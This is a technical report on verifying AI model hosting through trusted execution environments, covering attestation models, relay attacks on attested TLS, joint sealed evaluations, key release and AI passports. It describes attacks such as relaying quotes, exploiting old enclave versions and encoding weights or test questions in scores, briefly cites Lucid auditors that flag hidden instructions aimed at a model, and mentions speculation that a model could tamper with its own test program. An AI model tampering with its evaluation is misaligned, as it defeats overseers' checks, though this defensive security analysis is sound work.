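RFC 9334 describes two models for getting an attestation result to the relying party. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the raw evidence and has an attestation verifier check it. In the passport model, the machine gets a signed result from the verifier and presents it to anyone who asks. The relying party trusts the verifier that signed the result, as border officials trust the government that issued a traveller's passport. The passport model has no particular connection with AI passports. Its signed result covers the state of one machine and soon expires, whereas an AI passport is a lasting record of a model or job.

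Mihalcea recommends background checks where freshness matters most. Passports suit large services because the machine can show one result to many clients, and the attestation verifier doesn't need to be online each time. Background checks are also less private if an outside company does them, since that company learns who is connecting to which machine and when.

Cohere, a company that sells language models, uses both attestation models in a service called Model Vault Encrypted. The choice depends on the server's CPU, according to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*. In either case, the customer runs a small program, the proxy, which sends no requests until the server has passed attestation. The virtual machine generates a key pair, and its public key goes into the quote's free field. The proxy encrypts each request with that key, so Cohere's load balancer and network handle only ciphertext.

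On AMD servers, Cohere uses the background-check model. The proxy sends a nonce, receives the raw evidence, and itself checks the CPU's part against AMD's certificates. It uses NVIDIA's attestation service to check the GPU's part.

Intel servers follow the passport model. The virtual machine sends its evidence to Intel Trust Authority, Intel's attestation service, which issues a signed token only if the measurements match an approved policy. The customer's proxy then checks Intel's signature, the policy and the public key. Each token is valid for only a few minutes, so the result may be slightly out of date.

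Cohere describes Intel's service as independent, and it is independent of Cohere. But Intel also made the CPU, so the service doesn't give a customer who distrusts Intel an independent check. Intel offers to prove that the service itself ran unmodified code, but the proof consists of quotes from Intel's SGX enclaves.

The AMD arrangement gives the customer more control, but its results are harder to share. The proxy signs its result with a key that exists only inside the customer's running program, so others have little reason to trust it. In the three-party test, the developer and the institute would each have to check the evidence. With a token from a service that both accept, they could use the same result.

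### Combining the CPU's and GPU's evidence

A protected AI server produces at least two sets of evidence, one from the CPU, signed with an Intel or AMD key, and one from the GPU, signed with an NVIDIA key. A verifier needs the CPU evidence to check the software that sends work to the GPU, and the GPU evidence to confirm that the GPU is a genuine NVIDIA chip in confidential mode.

*Seamless Attestation of Intel® TDX and NVIDIA H100 TEEs*, by Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, describes how Intel and NVIDIA planned to combine attestation of a TDX virtual machine with attestation of an H100 GPU. A program in the virtual machine gets a nonce from Intel Trust Authority and uses it for both chips. The GPU's driver passes the nonce to the GPU, which returns a signed report. The program sends both sets of evidence to Intel Trust Authority, which forwards the GPU's part to NVIDIA.

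NVIDIA's service verifies the report's signature and checks whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates. It then compares the GPU's measurements with a signed list of correct values and returns a signed token. Intel's service checks that token, combines it with its own findings about the CPU, and signs the resulting composite token. The program can also call NVIDIA directly and keep two separate tokens, but Yeluri and colleagues, writing before the combined service existed, recommend the composite because it takes a single call. Cohere now uses composite attestation on both its Intel and AMD servers.

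The shared nonce shows only that both reports are fresh. A driver could be written to obtain a valid report from a GPU in a different server and present it as the report for the GPU it uses. The attestation verifier has to rule this out by checking the CPU's measurements, which should show that the virtual machine loaded a driver that requests the report from the GPU it actually uses.

When a model is split across eight GPUs, the relying party needs acceptable evidence for all eight, because each one holds part of the weights in readable form.

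### Why a matching hash is not enough

If every check succeeds and the measurements match, the institute knows that the server is running the program with the expected hash, but that program could still copy the questions into a file for the host. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) argues that a software hash is meaningful only when tied to something real, such as an audit. If a government forced a cloud company to install compromised software, a hash that nobody could connect to reviewed code would not protect customers.

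Matching the chip's measurement to the source code that reviewers read is difficult because the chip measures the program a compiler produces from that code. Compiling the same source twice often gives two slightly different programs, because compilers and packaging tools insert dates, folder names and other details of the machine they run on. Even a slight difference between the programs gives them completely different hashes.

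A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who compiles the source gets the same program and hash. A reviewer can read the source, build it, and compare the hash with the one in the quote. CENSUS could do this for only part of Intel's software. Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress on its virtual machine, but that it was not yet fully reproducible. Cohere states that its own software is open source and reproducible.

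If the developer does not want to publish the software that runs its model, an auditor acceptable to both sides could read the source privately, build it and sign the resulting hash. The institute would have to trust the auditor's judgement, but the auditor would not need to see the questions. The Trusted Computing Group favours audits that many customers share, since no one has the resources to review every program separately.

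Even after an audit, a supplier could send most customers the reviewed version and one customer a properly signed version with a backdoor. Transparency logs make this hard to hide. The supplier must publish the hash of every version in a public log, and customers refuse any machine whose measurements are missing from it. The log's operator regularly signs a single hash computed from all the entries so far. Anyone who saved an earlier signed hash can check that the operator has not changed or removed any entries since then. Customers also have to compare these signed hashes with each other, or a dishonest operator could show them different logs.

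Cohere publishes its expected measurements as signed releases, and on AMD servers the customer's proxy installs a release only if its signature also appears in a public log called Rekor. Apple also uses a log, publishing every production build of Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests too large for an iPhone. According to Unmitigated Risk, users' devices communicate only with servers whose measurements match the log. A log leaves a permanent public record of a bad version, which matters most to a supplier with a reputation to lose, but it does not guarantee that anyone has read the software.

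### Genuine evidence from the wrong machine

The institute usually contacts the server through Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts web connections. A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on secret keys and the server proves its identity with a certificate. The certificate shows that the server belongs to a particular organisation but not what software it runs. "Attested TLS" adds a quote to the connection so that the institute can check the software too.

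*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analysed two such protocols, Intel's RA-TLS and a draft proposed at the IETF. Both replace the ordinary certificate with attestation evidence, so the client no longer checks whose server it has reached. Somebody who controls the network can divert the connection to any other TEE that runs the same software, and the client will accept it. The developer's weights might end up in a country where its licence doesn't allow them. Worse, an attacker who had broken into one TEE anywhere in the world could divert other people's connections to it.

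The client can largely solve this problem by requiring both a valid quote and an ordinary certificate for the right server. Mihalcea recommends this combination, and also recommends tying the evidence to an identifier that the infrastructure provider has given the machine.

Relaying is a different attack, in which the attacker's machine has no acceptable evidence of its own. It passes the client's request to a genuine TEE, collects the quote, and presents it as its own. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, tested seven ways of tying evidence to a connection during the handshake. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. The property they wanted was:

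for every piece of evidence e, if a client accepts e on a connection with key x, and a TEE produced e on a connection with key y, then x = y

If this holds, the client and the TEE share the same connection and nobody can sit between them. It failed for all seven.

| | What the TEE puts in the quote | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The client's random number from TLS | Meta |
| 2 | A separate nonce for the attestation | |
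| 3 | A value computed from the client's first message (an "early exporter") | |
| 4 | The server's public key | |
| 5 | 2 and 3 | |
| 6 | 2 and 4 | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, a prototype from the Confidential Computing Consortium |
| 7 | 2, 3 and 4 | An IETF draft |

Row 1 is the fix Meta adopted after the Trail of Bits audit. It stops an attacker from reusing old quotes, but the attacker can still forward the random number to a real TEE and get a fresh quote. Sardar (2026), in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, notes that the auditors missed this because they had not used formal methods such as ProVerif. Meta has since changed its specification to row 6, according to Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*.

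Row 6 combines the nonce and public key in the same way as the institute's quote. An attacker can defeat it only after obtaining the server's private key, which is supposed to stay inside the TEE. The finding therefore matters less if TEEs reliably keep their secrets, an assumption Sardar and colleagues consider too optimistic. An attacker could also predict the key without stealing it if the machine generated poor random numbers, and some AMD processors have returned insufficiently random numbers while reporting success. A quote cannot show how securely the virtual machine generated its key.

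Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026), in *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, defend attestation during the handshake. They propose a newer binding, not in the table, computed from the server's public key and both sides' opening messages. Each side puts fresh random material into its messages, so the binding differs for every connection. Sheffer and colleagues argue that this stops relaying as long as the private key is generated inside the TEE and never leaves it, though they accept that the design still needs formal validation. Sardar and colleagues reply that the binding contains no secret shared by the two sides and so cannot prevent relaying.

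Sardar prefers to attest just after the handshake. Both sides can then compute an exporter value from the secrets of the finished connection, and the TEE includes it in the quote. An attacker in the middle would have separate connections to the client and the TEE, each with a different exporter value. The value in the quote would therefore not match the client's, even if the attacker had stolen the server's private key. Sardar has a stake in the argument because he helped write the draft that proposes this method at the IETF, but he and his colleagues have published their ProVerif models for others to check.

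Van Lare (2026), writing for the security company Anjuna in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, emphasises that the flaw is in the protocols, not in the chips or in attestation generally. Anjuna's product checks the TEEs first, gives a shared secret to those that pass, and uses that secret to set up the connection. This keeps evidence out of the handshake, but delivering the secret to the right TEE still requires a secure binding at that earlier step.

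### Affected systems and the standards response

The developers of Cocos AI, a system for running joint AI jobs inside TEEs, acknowledged the problem in February 2026, and the entry in the public catalogue of software flaws followed in March. NIST's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* covers Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, on AMD and Intel processors, and confirms that an attacker must first extract the server's temporary private key. No patch existed at the time. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) rates the flaw 7.5 out of 10, or "high". The entry names only Cocos AI, although some coverage, including SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), gives the impression that it also covers Meta and Edgeless Systems.

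Other suppliers published notices later. Sardar and colleagues list one from Edgeless Systems in July and several from Privasys in September. Privasys moved two of its libraries to attestation after the handshake. The Confidential Computing Consortium archived its prototype in July, and the IETF draft in row 7 was withdrawn the next day. According to the researchers' analysis, the systems from Edgeless Systems and Meta were still vulnerable as of September.

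The charter of the IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* working group calls for a standard that ties attestation to the TLS connection, with formal analysis done as the standard is written. By late September 2026, the group had adopted only a document on goals and use cases, according to IETF records. That document's June draft, by Mihalcea, treated binding to the connection as essential and cited the Cocos AI flaw as the reason. The two competing protocols, one attesting during the handshake and one after it, were still individual proposals.

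Cohere's design is less exposed to relaying because the proxy encrypts requests with the attested key itself, not only with a TLS connection's keys. A relay that forwarded the quote could not read the requests it received unless it had the matching private key, so the design also depends on the TEE to keep that key secret.

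## How parties run one AI job on sealed inputs

Remote attestation lets the developer and the institute check the host's server before sending it anything. To run a test together, they also need a procedure that brings the weights and the questions into the same TEE, runs only the agreed code and releases only the agreed result. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes such a procedure and a prototype built to implement it.

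### One test, from agreement to published result

1. The institute and a regulator agree on the test code and the questions.
2. The host starts a fresh TEE from a published software image. The TEE generates a key pair, and its quote covers both the image and the public key.
3. The developer checks the quote and uses the public key to set up a secret key that only the TEE can recover. It encrypts the weights with the secret key and sends them.
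4. The institute also checks the quote, then sends the test code and questions encrypted with a different secret key.
5. The TEE decrypts everything and runs the test code against the model in a sandbox, a closed-off area from which neither can tamper with the rest of the TEE.
6. The test code outputs one aggregate result, such as the percentage of correct answers.
7. The TEE publishes the result and a signed attestation in a transparency log, then shuts down.

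The attestation ties the result to its inputs:

attestation = Sign(chip key, measurements, H(weights), H(test code, questions), result)

Anyone can then check that a model with a certain hash got a certain score on a certain test, without seeing the model or the test. The signature has to cover the result, as Schnabl and colleagues describe, but the pseudocode in their appendix signs only the two hashes. If a programmer copied it exactly, a dishonest host could publish a false score with a valid signature.

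In this procedure the institute shows the test code only to the regulator, so the developer has to rely on the sandbox and on the rule that only one result comes out. A developer with valuable weights would probably want to read the code too, or have someone it trusts read it.

### Linking later answers to the tested model

A good score is of little use to customers if the developer can test one model and sell another. Schnabl and colleagues therefore add a stage for ordinary use. A new TEE downloads the test's attestation from the log and includes it in its own quote. The developer loads the weights, and the TEE shuts down if their hash differs from the one in the log. The user then sends an encrypted prompt and gets back a reply with its own attestation:

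attestation = Sign(chip key, measurements, H(weights), prompt, reply, score)

This check would have stopped the altered copy of DeepSeek at Prime Intellect. A user who receives a harmful reply can show the attestation to a regulator as proof of which model produced it. Each session gets a fresh TEE with empty memory, so nothing from one user's prompts remains for the next user.

Signing every reply in hardware is slow. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) reduces the delay by signing replies in batches. For a batch of four replies, A to D, the TEE hashes each reply, hashes the results in pairs, and hashes the two pair hashes together into a single value, which the chip signs. This structure is a Merkle tree. The recipient of C also gets the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B, which are enough to recompute the signed value but reveal nothing about the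 other replies. A recipient needs about log₂(n) extra hashes for a batch of n replies, or ten for a batch of 1,024.

Schnabl and colleagues also let the developer test a quantised version of a model that is too big for the TEE. Quantisation compresses the model by storing each weight in fewer bits. A separate run inside a TEE does the compression and attests that the model with one hash was made from the model with the other. The developer can then sell the full model with the compressed model's score. But the attestation does not show that the two models behave alike, and if the compressed model is less capable, a test for dangerous abilities could understate the risk.

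### What the prototype cost to run

The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion weights, compressed to 4 bits per weight. Schnabl and colleagues ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (article summaries) and ToxicChat (messages that may draw toxic replies). They compared an AWS Nitro Enclave with three unprotected set-ups: a machine with the same number of processor cores, a machine at the same price, and a GPU running the model at 16 bits per weight.

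| | Enclave | Same cores | Same price | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | 4 CPU cores | 4 CPU cores | 8 CPU cores | NVIDIA L40S |
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Correct on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summary (XSum) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
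| Toxic replies (ToxicChat) | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

At 1.84 tokens per second, the enclave takes about 15 hours to process 100,000 tokens, while the GPU takes about 8 minutes. The job costs about 48 times as much in the enclave ($5.80) as on the GPU ($0.12). The 21.7-times figure in the paper's introduction compares the unprotected four-core machine ($2.61) with the GPU.

Most of the difference comes from using a CPU. The enclave ran at 90% of the speed of the same number of unprotected cores, but each token cost about twice as much because Schnabl and colleagues had to rent a larger machine to hold the enclave.

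Protection had no clear effect on the scores. The three CPU set-ups ran the same compressed model, but their MMLU scores differed by up to four percentage points. With 500 questions and a score near 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 500), or about 2.2 points, so random variation could easily explain the difference. The GPU's higher scores come from its 16-bit weights and a different limit on prompt length.

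Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on several makers' TEEs, so that each reader can rely on a maker they trust instead of on AWS alone. Each TEE would then hold the weights and questions, so breaking into any one of them would expose both.

The prototype did not use a confidential GPU, which Schnabl and colleagues expected would cut the overhead to perhaps fivefold. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) have since run Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on an H100 in confidential mode. They put the overhead below 5%, but that figure comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article, not their own run. Even if confidential mode halved the GPU's speed, 100,000 tokens would cost about 24 cents instead of 12, provided hosts charged no extra for confidential machines. Computing costs are no longer a serious obstacle for tests that fit on one GPU.

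### Who decides when a key is released

In the procedure above, the developer and the institute send their secrets while the TEE waits. For a job that runs for weeks or restarts often, it is easier to leave encrypted files with the host and have a program, the key broker, send the decryption keys only after attestation succeeds. This step is called key release. The broker's policy lists the measurements it will accept, so anyone who can edit the policy can choose which software reads the secrets. The developer should therefore control the policy for the weights, and the institute should control the policy for the questions.

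*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, describes a detailed design for this. The TEE sends the broker a quote containing a temporary public key. The broker checks the quote and returns the decryption key, encrypted so that only that TEE can read it. The program in the TEE is a generic loader with no secrets of its own, so every party can inspect its source code, and one loader can serve many models.

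Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the broker. A cloud company's built-in key service is the most convenient, since some of these services can already check quotes. But an intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account can add themselves to the policy and decrypt the weights without attacking a TEE. The cloud company could also bypass the policy.

A developer that runs the broker on its own server avoids both problems, but it has to write the attestation checks correctly, protect the keys itself, and secure a connection over the internet.

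The broker can generate the key inside the TEE and never let it leave. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's recommendations effectively require this for models whose theft would be most dangerous. However, some TEEs have no permanent storage, so a broker in one of them loses the key if it stops running.

The developer also has to update the policy when the software changes. Suppose the developer finds a flaw in version 1 of the loader and installs version 2, but leaves version 1's measurement on the list. An attacker can start version 1, obtain the key with a genuine quote, and use the flaw to copy the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". They recommend removing old versions from the policy and logging every use of the key. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the broker offline until a job needs it.

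A policy that identifies only the machine can release a key to the wrong program. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes how this happens in Kubernetes, software that starts and stops programs across many servers. The quote covers what the virtual machine loaded at launch, so two programs that start on it later have the same quote, and each could collect the other's key. Confidential AI, which sells confidential computing, gives each program its own identity in its version of Kubernetes. Its broker withholds a program's key from any other program, and from the same program started with different options.

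### Pilots with two organisations

OpenMined's 2024 trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute mainly tested whether two organisations could agree on a job. The job ran GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on five rows of a biology dataset, using an H100 and an AMD CPU in Microsoft's cloud. Each side provided a mock version of its asset, with the right format but invented contents, so that a researcher could write test code without seeing the real one. Both sides then read and approved the code. Even with everyone on a single call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including 1 minute and 11 seconds of machine time.

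The 2026 pilot with Gemini used the same software, PySyft, and both sides had real secrets. AVERI's prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark produced by the industry group MLCommons, and from a reserve set that no model had processed. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute brought prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

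Trask and colleagues describe a procedure in which either side can rent the TEE. The only extra power this gives that side is to switch it off. Both sides must approve any code before it runs, and they agree beforehand who receives the result.

The code may contain trade secrets, so PySyft lets each side hide parts of it. A companion tool checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, which includes basic arithmetic on tables of numbers but nothing that can send data out of the TEE.

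Google could not meet this standard for Gemini. Replacing all of its private functions with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI could not inspect some of the code that ran or restrict it to the list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also cannot reproduce the TEE's operating system builds, because each build needs private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

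AVERI therefore still trusted Google in several places, though much less than if it had sent the prompts through Google's ordinary online service. Trask and colleagues found, as OpenMined had, that the main burden was people's time, here spent on legal agreements and code review.

### Leasing a model to an untrusted host

A developer may also want to lease its model to a customer who runs it on their own machines, which makes the customer both the host and the owner of the data. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a demonstration of such a lease, built with the start-up Mithril Security. The developer is guaranteed that the customer can't read the weights, that it will receive reliable reports of how much computing the customer does, and that it can switch the model off.

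The Future of Life Institute suggests that the United States could lease advanced models to allies in this way. The demonstration, which used Intel SGX on CPUs, was too slow and needed further protection against known hardware attacks. Its makers do not present it as ready for use.

In September 2026 the company OPAQUE released a proposed standard for the same problem, the Weight Custody Manifest. The developer signs a list of conditions, and a key broker releases the decryption key for the weights only to a machine that meets them. The broker checks evidence from the CPU and, where the conditions require it, from the GPU. The developer can withdraw access later, but refusing the key only prevents a program from starting again. A program that already has the key has to be shut down some other way.

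In *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration instead runs the broker and the protected program together in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 public tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. Passing them shows the code follows the standard's logic, but developers would still have to test the machines they planned to use.

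| Project | Stage | Hardware | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute and Mithril, 2023 | Demonstration | Intel SGX | Slow, with hardware attacks unresolved |
| OpenMined, 2024 | Pilot | AMD CPU, H100 | No real secrets |
| Schnabl and colleagues, 2025 | Prototype | AWS Nitro, no GPU | Small open model, public tests |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025 | Design | None | Nobody ran it as part of the work |
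| Trask and colleagues, 2026 | Pilot | Intel TDX, H100 | Some code uninspected, Google checks the evidence |
| OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, 2026 | Developer preview | AMD, Intel, H100 in OPAQUE's own runs | Public demonstration uses no real evidence |
| Confidential AI's key release | Company's own platform | Confidential virtual machines | Not built for joint testing |

Cohere also sells an encrypted service, which, like Confidential AI's platform, is for customers who want to use a model privately. The three-party test requires more than these services offer, because two owners must both approve the code and keep their secrets from each other. The Gemini pilot came closest to meeting these requirements.

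### Leaks through the agreed output

Even a single agreed score can carry hidden information. A test with 500 questions has 501 possible totals, so one total can carry up to about 9 bits (log₂ 501). Malicious test code could report 9 bits of the weights instead of the true total. Llama-3.1-8B is about 32 billion bits when compressed to 4 bits per weight, so copying it this way would take over three billion runs.

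The questions are easier to steal because they are short. A 200-character question is about 1,600 bits of plain text. A dishonest developer could supply model code that reads the question and encodes part of it in the number of answers it gets wrong, which would reveal the whole question in about 180 runs. If the agreed output were a 64-bit number that the model code could set freely, 25 runs would be enough.

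The parties can limit this by fixing the output's format, for example to one whole number per run. They can also round the result to leave fewer possible values. But the institute then cannot read the model's mistakes, check whether the scoring program judged an answer fairly, or run tests that need human judgement. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI decrypted the model's replies and had its own staff judge them. Google already sells access to that model, so the replies revealed little. The risk of imitation would be greater with an unreleased model.

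### Repeated runs and repeated prompts

Totals that are harmless individually can reveal more in combination. If the developer learns the score on 500 questions and then the score on the same test with one question removed, it can subtract one from the other to find out whether the model got that question right. The institute can refuse runs that differ so slightly, or limit the number of runs. It can enforce the limit by withholding the key to the questions, since no run can start without it.

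Another remedy, differential privacy, adds random noise to each result to hide the effect of any one question. The noise makes the score less accurate, and averaging the results of many runs removes some of the noise, so the institute still needs to limit the number of runs.

Counting runs also keeps a developer from cheating by reporting only its best result. Trask and colleagues cite an AI company that tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published only the best score. Attestation would have confirmed that score as genuine. The institute can prevent selective reporting by requiring the log to include every completed run, though this also exposes the developer's failed attempts.

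Repeated prompts threaten the weights even after the test, because someone who sends enough of them can learn about the model from its replies. Schnabl and colleagues leave this problem open. Sealing the prompts makes such copying harder to notice, since neither the developer nor the host can read them. The usage reports in the Future of Life Institute's demonstration would help a little, because an owner could see unusually heavy use without seeing the prompts. A strict limit on use would slow copying, but it would also hinder honest customers with heavy workloads.

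### Malicious code that both sides approved

A sandbox can keep test code from tampering with the TEE, but it can't detect a score that encodes a secret. Someone has to check the code, which takes time and may expose trade secrets. PySyft's agreed list of functions lets a party hide part of its code, but arithmetic in the hidden part can still alter a permitted output. The Gemini pilot showed that rewriting a commercial model to use only listed functions can also be too much work.

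Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tampered with its own test program, the TEE's hash would stop matching and the run would halt. Measurements taken at launch would not detect this tampering, so the TEE would have to keep measuring its software during the run.

Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, proposes checking secret code automatically. Despite the similar name, this method inspects software, whereas Schnabl and colleagues test models. It uses two public programs, each running in a TEE:

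- A builder compiles the secret source code and attests that source code with hash S produced a program with measurement M.
- An auditor runs agreed checks on the source code, such as searching for known security mistakes, and attests that source code with hash S got these results.

The institute compares the two attestations with the quote from the running server. If both attestations contain the same S, the build settings match, and the server's measurement is M, then the running program came from the source code that the auditor checked. The institute never sees that code. It also doesn't need a reproducible build of the secret program, because the builder attests to the link between source and program.

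The guarantee depends on how good the checks are, and an automatic search for known mistakes might easily miss code that hides a question in a score. A developer could also run many audits and show only the favourable ones, so Imamura recommends that the relying party decide in advance which checks it requires. If the chip maker withdraws trust in the firmware a TEE was using, the TEE's attestations stop being valid and the developer has to repeat the work.

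Imamura's prototype covers only part of the scheme. It ran a syntax check and the Bandit security scanner on a Python script inside Intel SGX and produced a signed result. Imamura recommends that a neutral company host the builder and auditor, because someone with physical access to a machine may be able to extract its signing key.

Checking code in advance works only if the code stays fixed. An analyst who explores private data interactively writes new commands after the TEE has started, and each could be an attempt to copy the data. *INTCC* (2026) treats the analyst as a possible attacker. While the commands run, it enforces the data owner's rules about where information may flow, and it produces evidence that the session obeyed them. The analyst's methods may be secret too, so it assumes the auditor who checks the evidence might steal them.

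## What an AI passport records and how to check it

A customer or regulator who sees the signed result of a joint test months later needs to know which model, software and chips it concerns. An AI passport can hold those facts in one record. No standard defines the term, and organisations use it for different things. In medical imaging, a passport documents how developers built a model. Lucid, which develops tools for verifying AI systems, uses the name for a certificate about a running application. DigiCert, which sells digital certificates, has an "AI Agent Passport" that identifies an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks by itself. These uses all differ from the passport model in RFC 9334, which is a way to deliver attestation results.

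### Passports for medical models

In *FUTURE-AI*, Lekadir, Osuala and colleagues (2021) proposed a model passport as part of a 55-point checklist for AI in medical imaging, drawn from five European research projects. The passport would record the model's intended use, the origin of its data, the experience of the people who labelled the images, the training settings, the test results and known points of failure. It would also list the responsible team and include a risk assessment.

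Developers would keep the passport up to date while the model is in use, because a model can lose accuracy as hospitals change their scanners and procedures. Lekadir and colleagues cite a study in which three versions of one radiology model became significantly inaccurate once their training data were more than eight months old. Their passport is purely documentation, and the two recommendations that define it include no request for a signature or evidence from hardware.

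Some of the same researchers later built a working version. In *AI Model Passport*, Kalokyri, Kalantzopoulos and colleagues (2025) describe the format and AIPassport, a tool for producing it. They developed both in ProCAncer-I, an EU-funded prostate cancer project with more than 14,300 patient cases and 9.5 million magnetic resonance images.

| Stage | What the passport records |
|---|---|
| Data collection | Who supplied each patient record and when, and how they anonymised it |
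| Curation | Who marked up the images, their years of experience, and whether software did the work |
| Dataset | A unique identifier, the publisher, the licence and the types of scan |
| Preparation | Each script, with its settings, inputs and outputs |
| Training | Settings, software versions and accuracy |
| Release | Purpose, possible misuse, licence and owner |

AIPassport collects most of this automatically by connecting existing tools. Git and DVC track versions of the code and data, MLflow logs the training, and MinIO stores the files. The developer lists the steps in a settings file and enters by hand only what the software can't detect, such as the model's purpose. Datasets, experiments and models each get an identifier, and every script, dataset and output gets a checksum, which is a hash for detecting changes.

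Kalokyri and colleagues demonstrated the tool on a lesion-segmentation model, which outlines suspected tumours on a scan. The passport recorded three preparation steps, including the conversion of the scans to another file format, each with its software version and checksums. It also recorded the training settings and the Dice coefficient, a measure of how far the model's outline overlaps with the reference outline. In one example, a different AI model had drawn an outline in the source data. That model can have its own passport, so a reader can trace the records from one passport to the next.

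The demonstration shows that the tool can gather these records, but not that the records would be reliable if the developer were dishonest. The checksums use MD5, a hash function. Since 2004 researchers have known how to make two different files with the same MD5 hash, so a developer could prepare such a pair, submit one file for audit and use the other. MD5 still detects accidental damage and mix-ups.

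A bigger weakness is that Kalokyri and colleagues describe no signature on the passport, so anyone who can edit it can replace a file and its checksum together. No hardware attests that the recorded scripts ran, either. The identities are therefore verifiable, as the paper calls them, only for people who trust the project's servers. To save storage, the passport covers only the model that the developers finally selected, so readers can't tell how many others they tried. When the paper appeared, only project members could access the tool's code, according to a footnote, although Kalokyri and colleagues call the tool open source.

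### Lucid's passport, field by field

Lucid's passport includes a signature and hardware evidence. Lucid's *AI Passports* describes the format. The product is in private alpha, open only to invited customers, and Lucid warns that its features may change.

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Application | Passport number, name and version |
| Dates | Time of issue and expiry, 30 days apart by default |
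| TEE | Type of TEE, its quote and a measurement |
| Auditors | Name and status of each safety check, and when it last ran |
| Container | Hash of the packaged application, and where the package is stored |
| SLSA level | A grade from 0 to 4 for how securely somebody built the software |
| Signature | Lucid's signature, in a common scheme called Ed25519, and a public key |

An "auditor" is a program that wraps open-source checking software and runs it in a TEE, according to Lucid's *Auditor Catalog*. Lucid's *Architecture Overview* describes how auditors work. They score each incoming request, for example giving a 5% risk that it contains hidden instructions meant to trick the model. A program called the policy engine compares the scores with the customer's rules and either blocks the request or passes it to the model. The auditors then check the reply the same way. The TEE signs the evidence,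 and Lucid's own service verifies the hardware quote before issuing a passport.

Lucid describes the passport's contents inconsistently. *Confidential Computing & TEEs* lists separate hashes for the model's weights, the auditors, the software environment and the settings. The published format has only one measurement and one container hash, and a reader can't tell from the passport whether either covers the weights. Lucid's *Technical Glossary* describes the passport as a bundle that includes the model's inputs and outputs, but the format has no fields for them. Such gaps are normal in an alpha product, but a customer who wants proof of which model ran should still ask which description is correct.

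A mock mode for development on ordinary computers imitates attestation with software keys. Lucid marks the resulting passports as not hardware-attested, but the published format does not include that marking either, so it is safest to check the quote itself.

### Chained records of each request

A passport describes the application as a whole. For individual requests, Lucid keeps a chain of signed records, each of which includes the hash of the record before it:

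hash of record n = H(contents of record n, hash of record n − 1)

If somebody alters record 40, its hash changes and no longer matches the hash stored in record 41. To hide the change, they would have to rewrite every later record too, and they can't sign the new versions without the key. Lucid keeps that key in a sandbox inside the TEE, where the program that handles requests can't reach it. When the application restarts, it gets a new key, and the first record of the new chain refers to the last record of the old one.

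An intruder who controlled the request-handling program could not take the key or rewrite old records. But the sandbox signs what that program gives it, so the intruder might still get false new records signed. The operator could also remove the most recent records and present a shorter but intact chain. Regularly publishing the latest hash in a transparency log would expose this, because the shortened chain would not contain that hash.

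Others are working on similar records, often called receipts. *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) proposes a small format that ties a decision about a request to the request's hash and the issuer's Ed25519 key. Anyone can check a receipt offline, but the check confirms only what the issuer's key signed, so a receipt for a mistaken or dishonest decision is equally valid. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* also promises to publish a format for chained receipts.

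### Checking a passport without trusting its issuer

The quickest check is to verify Lucid's signature. The passport contains a public key for this, but a forger could sign a fake passport with their own private key and include the matching public key. The reader therefore has to get Lucid's public key from a source other than the passport.

Even then, a valid signature shows only that Lucid approved the evidence, so anyone relying on it must also trust Lucid. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* makes the same objection to Microsoft's attestation service, a closed system whose users rely on Microsoft's signature instead of checking the hardware's evidence.

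Lucid's *Independent Attestation Verification* explains how to avoid this. The customer downloads the raw evidence, which contains the quote, the chip's certificates, the nonce, the measurements and the firmware version. For an AMD processor, the customer then checks the quote against certificates downloaded directly from AMD. Intel and NVIDIA have equivalent tools, though the guide's NVIDIA check relies on NVIDIA's online service.

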